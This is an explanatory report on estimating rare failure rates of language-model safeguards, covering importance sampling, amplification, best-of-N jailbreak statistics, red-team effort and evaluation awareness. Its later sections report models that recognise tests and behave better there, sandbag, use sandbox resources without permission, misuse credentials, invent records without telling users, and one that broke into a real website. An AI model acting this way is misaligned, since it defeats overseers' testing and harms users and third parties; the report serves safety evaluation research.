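Suppose a model gives one harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the altered model gives it half the time. Each appearance then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The answer appears about 250 times in 500 samples from the altered model, and 250 × 0.0002/500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the real model, the tester would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no failure.

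The method can go wrong when the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. Suppose the same total rate comes from two harmful answers. The real model gives the first with probability 2 in 100,000, and the altered model gives it half the time. The real model gives the second with probability 8 in 100,000, but the altered model gives it once in 10,000 times. The second answer will probably be missing from 500 samples, and the estimate is then five times too low. If it appears once, that one sample has a weight of 0.8 and raises the estimate to about 16 times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased, so these errors average out over many repetitions, but a tester normally runs the test once.

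*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies the problem in a deliberately simple setting. The models had one, two or four layers, far fewer than commercial models, and always chose the most likely next fragment of text. Only the inputs, such as strings of random English words, were random, and a "failure" occurred when the model chose one particular fragment. For each of eight kinds of input, Wu and Hilton picked 256 fragments with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times, which is rarely enough for direct sampling to produce the chosen fragment even once.

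Importance sampling, which here meant drawing inputs that made the fragment more likely, gave the best estimates. Activation extrapolation came second. It fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model and calculates how much of the distribution's tail would produce the fragment. Both did better than direct sampling. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, so the scores rank the methods but do not show how far off the raw estimates were.

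ARC is nevertheless more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the failure, which is practically impossible for some models. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that nobody knows how to reverse, no search would find an input that gives a chosen output. But anyone could estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's results as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a weakness in the best version of activation extrapolation that Wu and Hilton tested. This version splits the model's internal values into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them as if they were independent. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and when they do, the estimate is biased.

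Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers. They first drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries from each of five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6 percent of the queries when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74 percent of the queries produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000. Olmo 3 7B had the lowest figures, 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

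Another model judged these answers, and with so many samples, even rare false alarms matter. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of queries, even if the tested model always refused. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms on its answers were much rarer than that.

To estimate these rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then mixed the altered model with the original to keep the weights from varying too much, and used a tenth of the queries to choose the best mixture. Estimates from 1,000 answers per query generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. They report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 samples were enough for rates around 1 in 10,000.

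The direct counts are a weak check on the lowest rates. A query with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 can easily produce no failures in 10,000 answers, and the comparison leaves out every query with no observed failures. Even ten failures in 10,000 answers are consistent with any rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The paper includes estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which direct sampling on this scale cannot confirm.

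A very low estimate may apply only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries, without trying to get around the safeguards. Phi-4, another of the five models, had an estimated failure rate of 5 in a trillion on one query and 1.5 in 1,000 on a rewording of it. To learn about real use, a tester therefore needs estimates for many wordings. Using 30 percent of the reworded queries, Angell and colleagues closely predicted how likely the highest failure rate among the other 70 percent was to exceed a given level. However, they split the queries at random, so rewordings of the same request could be in both groups. Predicting the highest failure rate among new requests would be harder.

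Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internals, both to alter the model and to calculate the weights. Developers have this access, as does anyone studying an open model, but outside testers who can only send prompts do not. The experiments covered single questions to models that do not reason before answering. The paper describes how to extend the method to longer conversations, where the tester would also need a model of how users reply.

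### Amplifying a failure and extrapolating back

A tester can also measure the failure rate in altered versions of a model that fail more often, then extrapolate to the original. In a forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri combined Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with a version of it that rarely refuses, in varying proportions. Once the failure rate was below one half, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increased. If the mixture failed 10 percent of the time with a 60 percent share of the original and 1 percent of the time with a 70 percent share, the line would predict a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model alone.

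The figure of 30 in the title comes from a test of sorting prompts, not of measuring their failure rates. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that had produced no harmful answer in 100 samples, and tested how well their estimates separated prompts that produced at least one in 100,000 samples from prompts that produced none. Their method did as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. But estimates that were all too low by a factor of 100 would sort the prompts just as well. The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but it was not compared with the version that Angell and colleagues recommend. Pernice and Aranguri sampled from the model that rarely refuses without first adjusting it to resemble the original.

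Reichherzer and colleagues checked the rates themselves. Their method, ALE, needs two versions of a model, from before and after training that made a particular failure rarer. The training changed the log-probability of every possible next fragment. ALE reverses this change and then continues in the same direction, which makes the failure more common than in the earlier version. The amplification level *a* is −1 for the later version, 0 for the earlier one and positive when ALE goes past the earlier one.

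ALE first samples answers at a range of levels without labelling them. From how far the answers have drifted away from those of the earlier version, it estimates where the failure rate is still growing steadily, and picks one level *a*\* near the end of that range. It then labels 1,024 new answers at that level. The share of failures among them is the rate *P*\*. For every failure, the software also calculates how quickly the probability of that exact answer changes with *a*. The average of these values is *s*, the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. The estimate for any lower level *b* is

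*P*(*b*) = *P*\* × exp[(*b* − *a*\*) × *s*]

In the paper's main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens, and it fails if it uses an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. At level 4.5, 124 of the 1,024 answers (12 percent) failed. The later version is 5.5 units away. If the slope were 1.5, its estimated failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000. Over that distance, a slope 10 percent smaller would make the estimate 2.3 times as high.

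Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 combinations of model version and coding task, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts in 37 of them. On average, each pair of versions required 1,024 labelled answers and around 2,000 unlabelled ones, whereas measuring the rarest failures directly can take hundreds of thousands.

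The same 1,024 answers also give an importance sampling estimate, so the paper can compare the two methods. The table shows five of the twelve results for longer pieces of code, where a model can fail in several ways. The second column gives the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures. A ratio of 1 would mean that the estimate matched the direct count.

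| Direct count, per 100,000 | Failures also seen under amplification | Ratio for ALE | Ratio for importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 9 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

When the amplified model produced few of the real model's failures, importance sampling gave estimates that were too low by a factor of up to about 77, or too high by a factor of 11, much as in the example with two harmful answers. It did better than ALE when the amplified model produced nearly all of the real model's failures. A tester who uses these methods because direct counting would take too many samples cannot calculate the second column, so cannot tell which estimate to trust. Error bars calculated from the sampled answers do not help, because they cannot account for kinds of failure missing from the sample.

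ALE's good results in the first two rows are also hard to explain, because the slope comes entirely from failures that the amplified model produced, and other failures may not become rarer at the same rate. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Whether the method works for harmful conversations is unknown.

### Growth with repeated tries

Someone whose request meets a refusal can try again, and a program can do so thousands of times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate what share of harmful requests would succeed at least once in *N* tries. They give each request its own success probability θ, so that it withstands *N* independent tries with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. They then assume that the values of θ across requests follow a Beta distribution,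 a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging over this distribution gives, for large *N*,

share of requests that succeed ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α)

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The part in square brackets does not depend on *N*, so α alone determines how quickly the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks as *N* grows. A small α means that many requests have success probabilities very close to zero, so they keep failing over many attempts. A large β means that few requests succeed easily. The average success rate on the first try is α/(α + β).

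Two of the attack programs that Feng and colleagues ran against GPT-4.1 mini show why both parameters matter. For the first, the fitted values were α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, which imply a success rate of 27 percent on the first try. For the second, they were α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which imply 15 percent. With ten times as many tries, 69 percent of the requests that had resisted the first program still resist it, compared with only 43 percent for the second. After 1,000 tries, the first had succeeded on 75 percent of requests and the second on 93 percent. A test with one try per request would have ranked the two programs in the reverse order. The formula and these results show that risk grows faster when α is larger, although Feng and colleagues write at one point that it grows rapidly when α is small.

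The experiments covered 159 requests and 12 combinations of attack program, model and grader, with 10,000 tries per request as the reference. The researchers used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000. The best version of the method starts from the observed share after 100 tries and uses only α to extrapolate. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler calculation that assumes each request's true success probability equals its observed rate. The simpler calculation tends to underestimate the risk because it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 tries will never succeed. The Beta model's errors also tended to be underestimates, and the largest was 6 points.

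The Beta distribution passed the paper's statistical checks for fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the other three results partly to an unusually large number of requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. The forecasts also depend on the grader, because they predict its verdicts. In one case, two graders that scored the same attack on the same model differed by almost 10 points after 1,000 tries. Any false alarms from a grader accumulate with repeated tries, as in the experiment by Angell and colleagues.

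Extrapolating much further depends on the Beta model's assumption that every request eventually succeeds, which the data can hardly test. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some share of requests can never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. For the first attack program, the basic formula predicts that 92 percent of requests would succeed within a million tries. If 20 percent of requests can never succeed, the share cannot exceed 80 percent. A request that has failed 1,000 times could belong to either group, because by the rule of three its success probability could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 1,000.

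### What each method estimates

The methods estimate different quantities, and systems with the same average failure rate can differ greatly on the others. Suppose one system fails one time in ten on one of 1,000 prompts and never on the rest, while a second system fails one time in 10,000 on every prompt. If the prompts are equally common, both systems fail on 1 in 10,000 answers. The worst prompt fails 1,000 times as often in the first system as in the second. But someone who tries every prompt 10,000 times can expect to see at least one failure on only 0.1 percent of prompts in the first system and on about 63 percent in the second.

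| Method | What varies | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value extrapolation | Prompts | The highest elicitation probabilities in a larger set | Future prompts come from the same source, and the tail has a Gumbel shape |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Prompts | The share of prompts that cause a failure | The altered inputs include the important failures |
| Importance sampling over answers | Answers to one prompt | That prompt's failure rate | The altered model fails in the same ways as the real one |
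| Amplification | Answers to one prompt | That prompt's failure rate | The trend continues down to the real model |
| Beta model | Tries at each request in a set | The share of requests that succeed within *N* tries | Success probabilities follow a Beta distribution |

A developer could combine some of these methods, for instance by using importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities and extreme-value theory to extrapolate them to more prompts, but the errors of both would then affect the result. None of the estimates can replace the upper limit from a clean test, which is valid for independent trials whatever the tail or trend looks like. They are more useful for finding prompts that need more direct testing, or for checking whether a change to the safeguard made a known failure rarer.

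All of these methods also need a rule for deciding whether an answer is a failure. The rule can be broad. ARC suggests asking another language model whether a piece of code contains any bugs, without listing the bugs in advance. But a failure that the grader misses counts as a success, however often it occurs, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that the grader would not detect. The makers of the altered models also choose each change with a known behaviour in mind, such as complying with harmful requests or writing an insecure comparison. Someone who reads amplified answers may still notice an unexpected problem, but they would have to define it and write a test for it before any of these methods could estimate how often it occurs.

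## When test conditions differ from real use

A test with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests drawn in the same way as the test prompts. After release, people send requests that differ from those prompts in subject, length and purpose, and a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in the two. A developer who applies the limit to real use assumes that neither difference matters much.

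### What connects a test to real use

Suppose that a filter fails only on one kind of request, such as long conversations in a particular dialect, and that it fails on all of them. If these requests make up one in a million test prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance of finding no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the failure rate, or about 300 failures in a million requests. If the same kind makes up one in a hundred real requests, the filter will fail about 10,000 times in a million. A tester would need about three million prompts from the same source to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one failure. If the source contained no requests of this kind, a larger test would not find the failure either.

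Kaur makes the general argument that failures can be concentrated in inputs that make up almost none of the test but almost all of real use, so a test with no failures can't by itself put an upper limit on the failure rate in use.

A tester can get a limit by assuming a cap on how different the two mixtures are. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all kinds of request, of each kind's share multiplied by its failure rate. If no kind is more than *w* times as common in use as in the test, and each kind fails equally often in both, then

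failure rate in use ≤ *w* × failure rate in the test

Suppose that long conversations make up 1 percent of a 10,000-prompt test but 20 percent of real requests. Then *w* is 20, and the limit rises from 3 to 60 in 10,000. In the dialect example, *w* is 10,000 and the formula gives a limit of 3, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed 1. Developers can lower *w* by adding more of the underrepresented requests to the test, which takes far fewer added prompts than enlarging the whole test, but they can do this only for kinds of request they have thought of.

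### Public test sets and ordinary traffic

Kaur measured how similar the prompts in two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, were to 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. One measure was based on the words two prompts share, and the other on a neural network's numerical summary of their meaning. The test prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real queries was 0.057 and 0.055, about a third as high.

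Some of this gap was inevitable, because every prompt in the test sets asks for something harmful, while chatbot users ask about all kinds of things. Prompts on any single theme would resemble each other more than they resembled general traffic. Kaur also measured distances between whole sets of prompts and found that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). This fits poorly with Kaur's description of both as samples from one narrow region.

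Kaur says the main limit of the comparison is that it uses ordinary traffic rather than attack traffic. A test set could differ greatly from everyday questions but closely resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

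How much two kinds of request differ in text also doesn't reliably predict how much their failure rates differ. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, tested AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) in seven languages. Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that the agents completed harmful tasks at very similar rates in all seven, although the researchers had expected weaker safeguards in languages with less training data. But in the experiment by Angell and colleagues, just rewording a request changed the failure rate enormously. To learn whether a difference between two kinds of request matters, testers have to measure failures on both.

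### Single prompts and refusal rates

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticises the common shortcut of sending the model a single prompt and scoring the reply. People can extract harmful information gradually, so a model that answers the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes the paper's example of a user who presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner. Each question can look harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people.

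The other shortcut is to count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a high score, even though it would leave a person in crisis without support. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends also counting refusals of harmless requests, as it did for Claude Opus 5. Refusal scores are still used in combination with other measures. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a safety index in December that combines four public tests with one that checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

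To make test conversations more realistic, Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the model under test. The tested model fails a conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate, so the failure rate is per conversation. If every reply had an independent 1 percent chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with ten replies would fail 9.6 percent of the time. A per-conversation rate is therefore not directly comparable with a rate for single prompts.

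Tests by Cisco, which sells security products, show that switching from single prompts to longer, multi-turn attacks can also change which model looks safer. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports results for 15 commercial models. Gemini 3 Pro failed on about 18 percent of single prompts but 73 percent of longer attacks. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from a few percent to nearly 25 percent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest on longer attacks, about 8 percent. The two tests must differ in more than length, because the extra chances to fail in a longer attack cannot explain why Nova 2 Lite's failure rate fell.

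Results from single prompts and longer conversations can also differ by subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless replies to single prompts than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations, so no single correction factor would convert one set of results into the other.

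Sometimes the tested system is not the one people use. In Cisco's tests, turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, in which the model works through a problem before answering, roughly halved its 88 percent failure rate on longer attacks. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, which tests advanced models, received an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2. That version was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a more capable version is cautious when the aim is to measure dangerous capabilities, but the released model's safeguards could be stronger or weaker than those tested.

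### Models that recognise a test

Test results can be misleading even when the prompts match real requests, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is easiest to measure when the model mentions it in its written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that such mentions rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. But counting mentions misses cases where the model recognises a test without writing so.

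Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The table gives the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes from Anthropic's system card.

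| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The score would count a choice that became more harmful the same way as one that became safer, so it does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than it should in 43 percent of tests. The post criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The percentage is also hard to interpret without a control. If the same method gave high scores to many conversations with real users, some of the 43 percent would be false alarms.

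Models may behave better when they think they are being tested. The 2025 research by Apollo and OpenAI supports this concern, with causal evidence that awareness of a test made covert misbehaviour rarer. But in a more recent study, described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about how a test works or what it rewards respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that thinks it is being tested on persistence might treat a warning as an obstacle to overcome.

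In November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, a test in which agents did routine tasks in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that had been deliberately weakened, so the agents could use outside resources without permission. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives misuse rates of 25.8 percent for Claude Mythos 5, 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6 to 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), Oscar O'Rahilly, one of the researchers, said that in other experiments Claude sometimes followed restrictions better when it took a situation to be real. The Siren rates do not estimate how often such misuse happens in everyday work, partly because the models ran without the protections in Anthropic's products.

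A model can also mistake real use for a test, and if it is less careful in tests, it can then cause real harm. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an evaluation of an OpenAI model by the company Irregular. The testers told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real site as if it were part of the exercise.

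### Why a longer test does not help

Suppose that, before a test, a tester assigns a 50 percent probability that the model never fails, a 45 percent probability that it fails once in 1,000 requests in both tests and real use, and a 5 percent probability that it fails once in 1,000 requests in real use but detects every test and never fails during one. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities after a test with no failures.

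| Clean trials | Safe | Fails everywhere | Fails only in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 520 | 61.2% | 32.7% | 6.1% |
| 2,995 | 87.3% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | under 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.9% | under 0.1% | 9.1% |

The test almost rules out a model that fails everywhere. But a safe model and one that fails only in real use are both certain to pass, so the odds between them remain 10 to 1 however long the test is. Kaur derives this limit from the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. It implies that the answers together cannot contain more information about the model's safety than its single decision about how to behave in tests.

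Positive controls are also less reliable when a model can recognise the test. Suppose a red-team procedure elicits harm from the control, a known unsafe model, 90 percent of the time and from an acceptable model 10 percent of the time. A clean result then cuts the odds that a new model is unsafe by a factor of nine. But if the new model recognises the procedure and the control did not, the 90 percent figure no longer applies. If an unsafe model that recognises the procedure produces harm only 10 percent of the time, a clean result does not change the odds.

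The developer therefore needs other evidence that the model behaves the same way in use as in testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case against severe misalignment across all situations partly on experience with earlier models and on how the company trained the current ones. It makes a separate argument about misalignment that appears only in some contexts. The limitations it lists include that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful or harder to find than expected.

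### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging mainly affects tests of capabilities. If a model hides an ability to help with weapons, its developer may choose safeguards that are too weak, even if every test of those safeguards is accurate. Searching transcripts for signs of sandbagging, as AISI did, can find careless cases. Instructing a model to underperform, as researchers did with Astra, provides known cases for checking whether the search works, but a model that sandbags without being told to might do so differently.

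Another method is to train the model further on examples of the task done well and see whether its score rises sharply. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply the examples, such as known software vulnerabilities. It cannot elicit an ability that people lack, because they cannot supply examples of it. The developer must also assume that the extra training reveals the ability instead of teaching it. If the training teaches the ability, the developer will overestimate what the original model could do, which is usually safer than underestimating it.

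Testers can also set up a honeypot, a situation in which the model could misbehave and seems unlikely to be caught. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a honeypot can show misalignment if the model misbehaves, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the test.

### More realistic tests

If a model recognises only some tests, making them more realistic improves the evidence. Suppose that it recognises a share *a* of test prompts, always behaves well on those, and treats the others as real. If recognition is unrelated to which prompts would cause failures, the upper limit after a clean test is

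3/[(1 − *a*)*n*]

With 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 6 in 10,000 if the model recognises half of the prompts as tests, and 30 in 10,000 if it recognises 90 percent. If it recognises them all, the trials set no limit. The most dangerous requests may be the easiest to recognise as tests, because few real users send them. If so, the true limit is higher than the formula gives. The 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 cannot be used as *a*, because it comes from audit transcripts and includes changes in either direction.

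OpenAI warns that test environments that seem realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as tests. It still finds test scores useful for comparing models, because models that did better in tests of whether they respect warnings also tended to do better in real use. But a correct ranking does not show how often any one model fails, and a pattern in ordinary behaviour is weak evidence about catastrophic failures that have never occurred.

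### Replayed conversations and live monitoring

OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations with users and has different models continue them, so the prompts are realistic and every model starts from the same point. For agents, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the software project and a record of the original session.

The method works best for plain conversations, where the model has only the text to tell it whether the situation is real. When an agent takes a step that the original agent did not, the simulator has to invent a response, and inconsistencies can reveal that the environment is artificial. A developer who relies on the results must assume that the model cannot tell the simulation from real use, and that future requests will resemble past ones. The second assumption may be wrong when a new model has new abilities, because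 people will use it for things they could not do before. The earlier replies in each conversation may also come from an older model, so the new model may face situations that its own replies would not have led to.

Monitoring real use avoids the need for simulation, but it covers only failures that the monitors detect. OpenAI notes that when a safeguard blocks an action, it also hides what the model would have done next. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and some are too harmful to wait for. OpenAI therefore has auditor agents search for misbehaviour by changing tasks and adapting to the model's responses. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Because the agents choose the tasks, these findings can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen in real use.

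### Reading and suppressing awareness

Examining a model's internal activity can reveal that it recognises it is being tested, even when it does not say so. If testers find no sign of this awareness, the developer has better grounds for treating the model's behaviour as typical. This assumes that the tools detect every form of awareness that affects behaviour. Testers can check the tools on cases where they know what the model believes, for example by telling it that a situation is a test, but awareness that the model forms from subtle clues may look different internally.

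A direct way to measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is to weaken the internal activity associated with that awareness and rerun the test. If misbehaviour becomes more common, the original test understated it. If nothing changes, the result supports what the post on Mythos 5.2 calls evaluation invariance, meaning the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

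Comparing a model with a version whose awareness of being tested has been suppressed is convincing only if the change removes that awareness and little else. Any internal change might weaken the model's refusals, so testers can make an unrelated change of the same size as a control. They also have to check that the awareness is gone, but they usually do this with the same kind of tools that found it, so a form of awareness the tools can't detect could remain. Tests can also miss rare failures. Even if neither version fails in 1,000 independent trials, the version with suppressed awareness could still fail many times as often as the original.

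## Measuring safeguards against people who try to defeat them

A failure rate measures how often a safeguard fails on requests from a fixed source, but attackers change each request based on the last reply and can reuse or share any request that works.

### Why an attacked safeguard has no single failure rate

Suppose a filter misses 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, and the requests it misses all share some feature. Someone who doesn't know about the feature needs about 10,000 tries on average to get through, while someone who does gets through every time, as does everyone they tell. The same filter therefore has a failure rate of 0.01 percent for one person and 100 percent for the other. The rate also depends on the person's skill, time and money.

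Evaluators therefore measure the effort needed to defeat a safeguard in hours of expert work, dollars, or the number of campaigns it takes to find a universal jailbreak. They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a serious harmful project needs many exchanges with a model, so a single answer is of little help to an attacker, as Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, explains in *State of Jailbreaks*. An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then use it until the developer blocks it.

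### What a failed attack proves

A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. Kaur counts a second trial only if testers start over with a different person or random seed and keep nothing from the first. If ten experts share notes, their work is therefore closer to one trial than to ten.

How much a failed campaign proves depends on two probabilities. Kaur writes *q*₁ for the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and *q*₀ for the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If *n* independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

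[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

The table shows the results for several procedures. Kaur's rates are illustrative, not measured from real red teams, and the last row is an added limiting case.

| Procedure | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Factor by which a clean result cuts the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 separate prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 |
| 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 10% | about 59,000 |
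| 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 |

One campaign that separates safe systems from unsafe ones gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at the rates in the top row. But five campaigns by a team that breaks nearly everything give less evidence than one by a team that breaks only unsafe systems. The attack success rate, the figure usually published, corresponds to *q*₁ alone, so it does not show which kind of team ran the campaign. A successful attack is also weak evidence when *q*₁ and *q*₀ are close. At 90 and 85 percent, it raises the odds that the system is unsafe by only 6 percent.

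AISI's red team has broken every system it has tested, so given enough time it might succeed against good and poor safeguards alike. A time limit makes its results more informative. A one-hour campaign would have broken the system that fell in 10 minutes, but probably not the one that took more than 7 hours. A report of a failed campaign therefore needs to give the time and resources the testers had, or nobody can estimate *q*₁.

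Estimating *q*₁ also requires a positive control. A model with no safeguards would be a poor control, because any competent tester can get harmful answers from it. The measured *q*₁ would be close to 100 percent, which would not show whether the testers could find one subtle gap in a strong filter. A better control would be a copy of the real system with a gap deliberately added, provided that the testers did not know where the gap was.

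Kaur considers *q*₀ even harder to estimate, because estimating it requires a system known to be acceptable. A tester who knows only an upper limit for *q*₀ can use that limit in the formula. This understates the evidence from a failed attack, which is safer than overstating it.

### Hours of expert time

The table gives the time that AISI's experts needed to find universal jailbreaks, from its trends report and from Davies's talk.

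| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests compared with biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

As the last row shows, a model can look very robust in its system card while people post harmful answers from it on social media within hours, because developers have put most of their effort into a narrow set of biological requests. AISI also compared models' scores on a science benchmark with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness, and AISI attributes most of the improvement to work on safeguards.

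Davies describes the time needed to break a safeguard as "a pretty rough metric". One reason is that it depends on what the testers already knew. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, so the time excludes the work of discovering it. The expert had to develop a new method for the 7-hour attack. AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer. It also cautions that a model's willingness to answer does not show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

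Chance also affects the comparison, since AISI describes one evaluation of each system. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour of work, one success after 7 hours is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with an average time to success of about 2 to 280 hours. Two equally strong safeguards would produce an increase this large only about 2 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the factor of about 40 that AISI reports could easily have been 5 or 200.

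In May 2026, The Indian Express carried a New York Times report that AISI's team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The article does not name the version or say whether the method worked on most hacking requests. The six-hour figure is for hacking, so it cannot be compared directly with the 7 hours for biological misuse, and it does not show whether safeguards have weakened or improved since the earlier tests.

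### Searching combinations of known attacks

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tried to make such comparisons more systematic. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 with the same 1,500 attacks, built from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so none adapted to a model's replies.

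The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more. If it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the full set in at least one domain.

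| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert's attacks were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks for Grok and 26 times as likely for Gemini, even though the expert did not tailor them to any model. The share of attacks that succeed therefore depends heavily on who chooses them. But the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini had nearly the same order of vulnerability under both kinds of attack.

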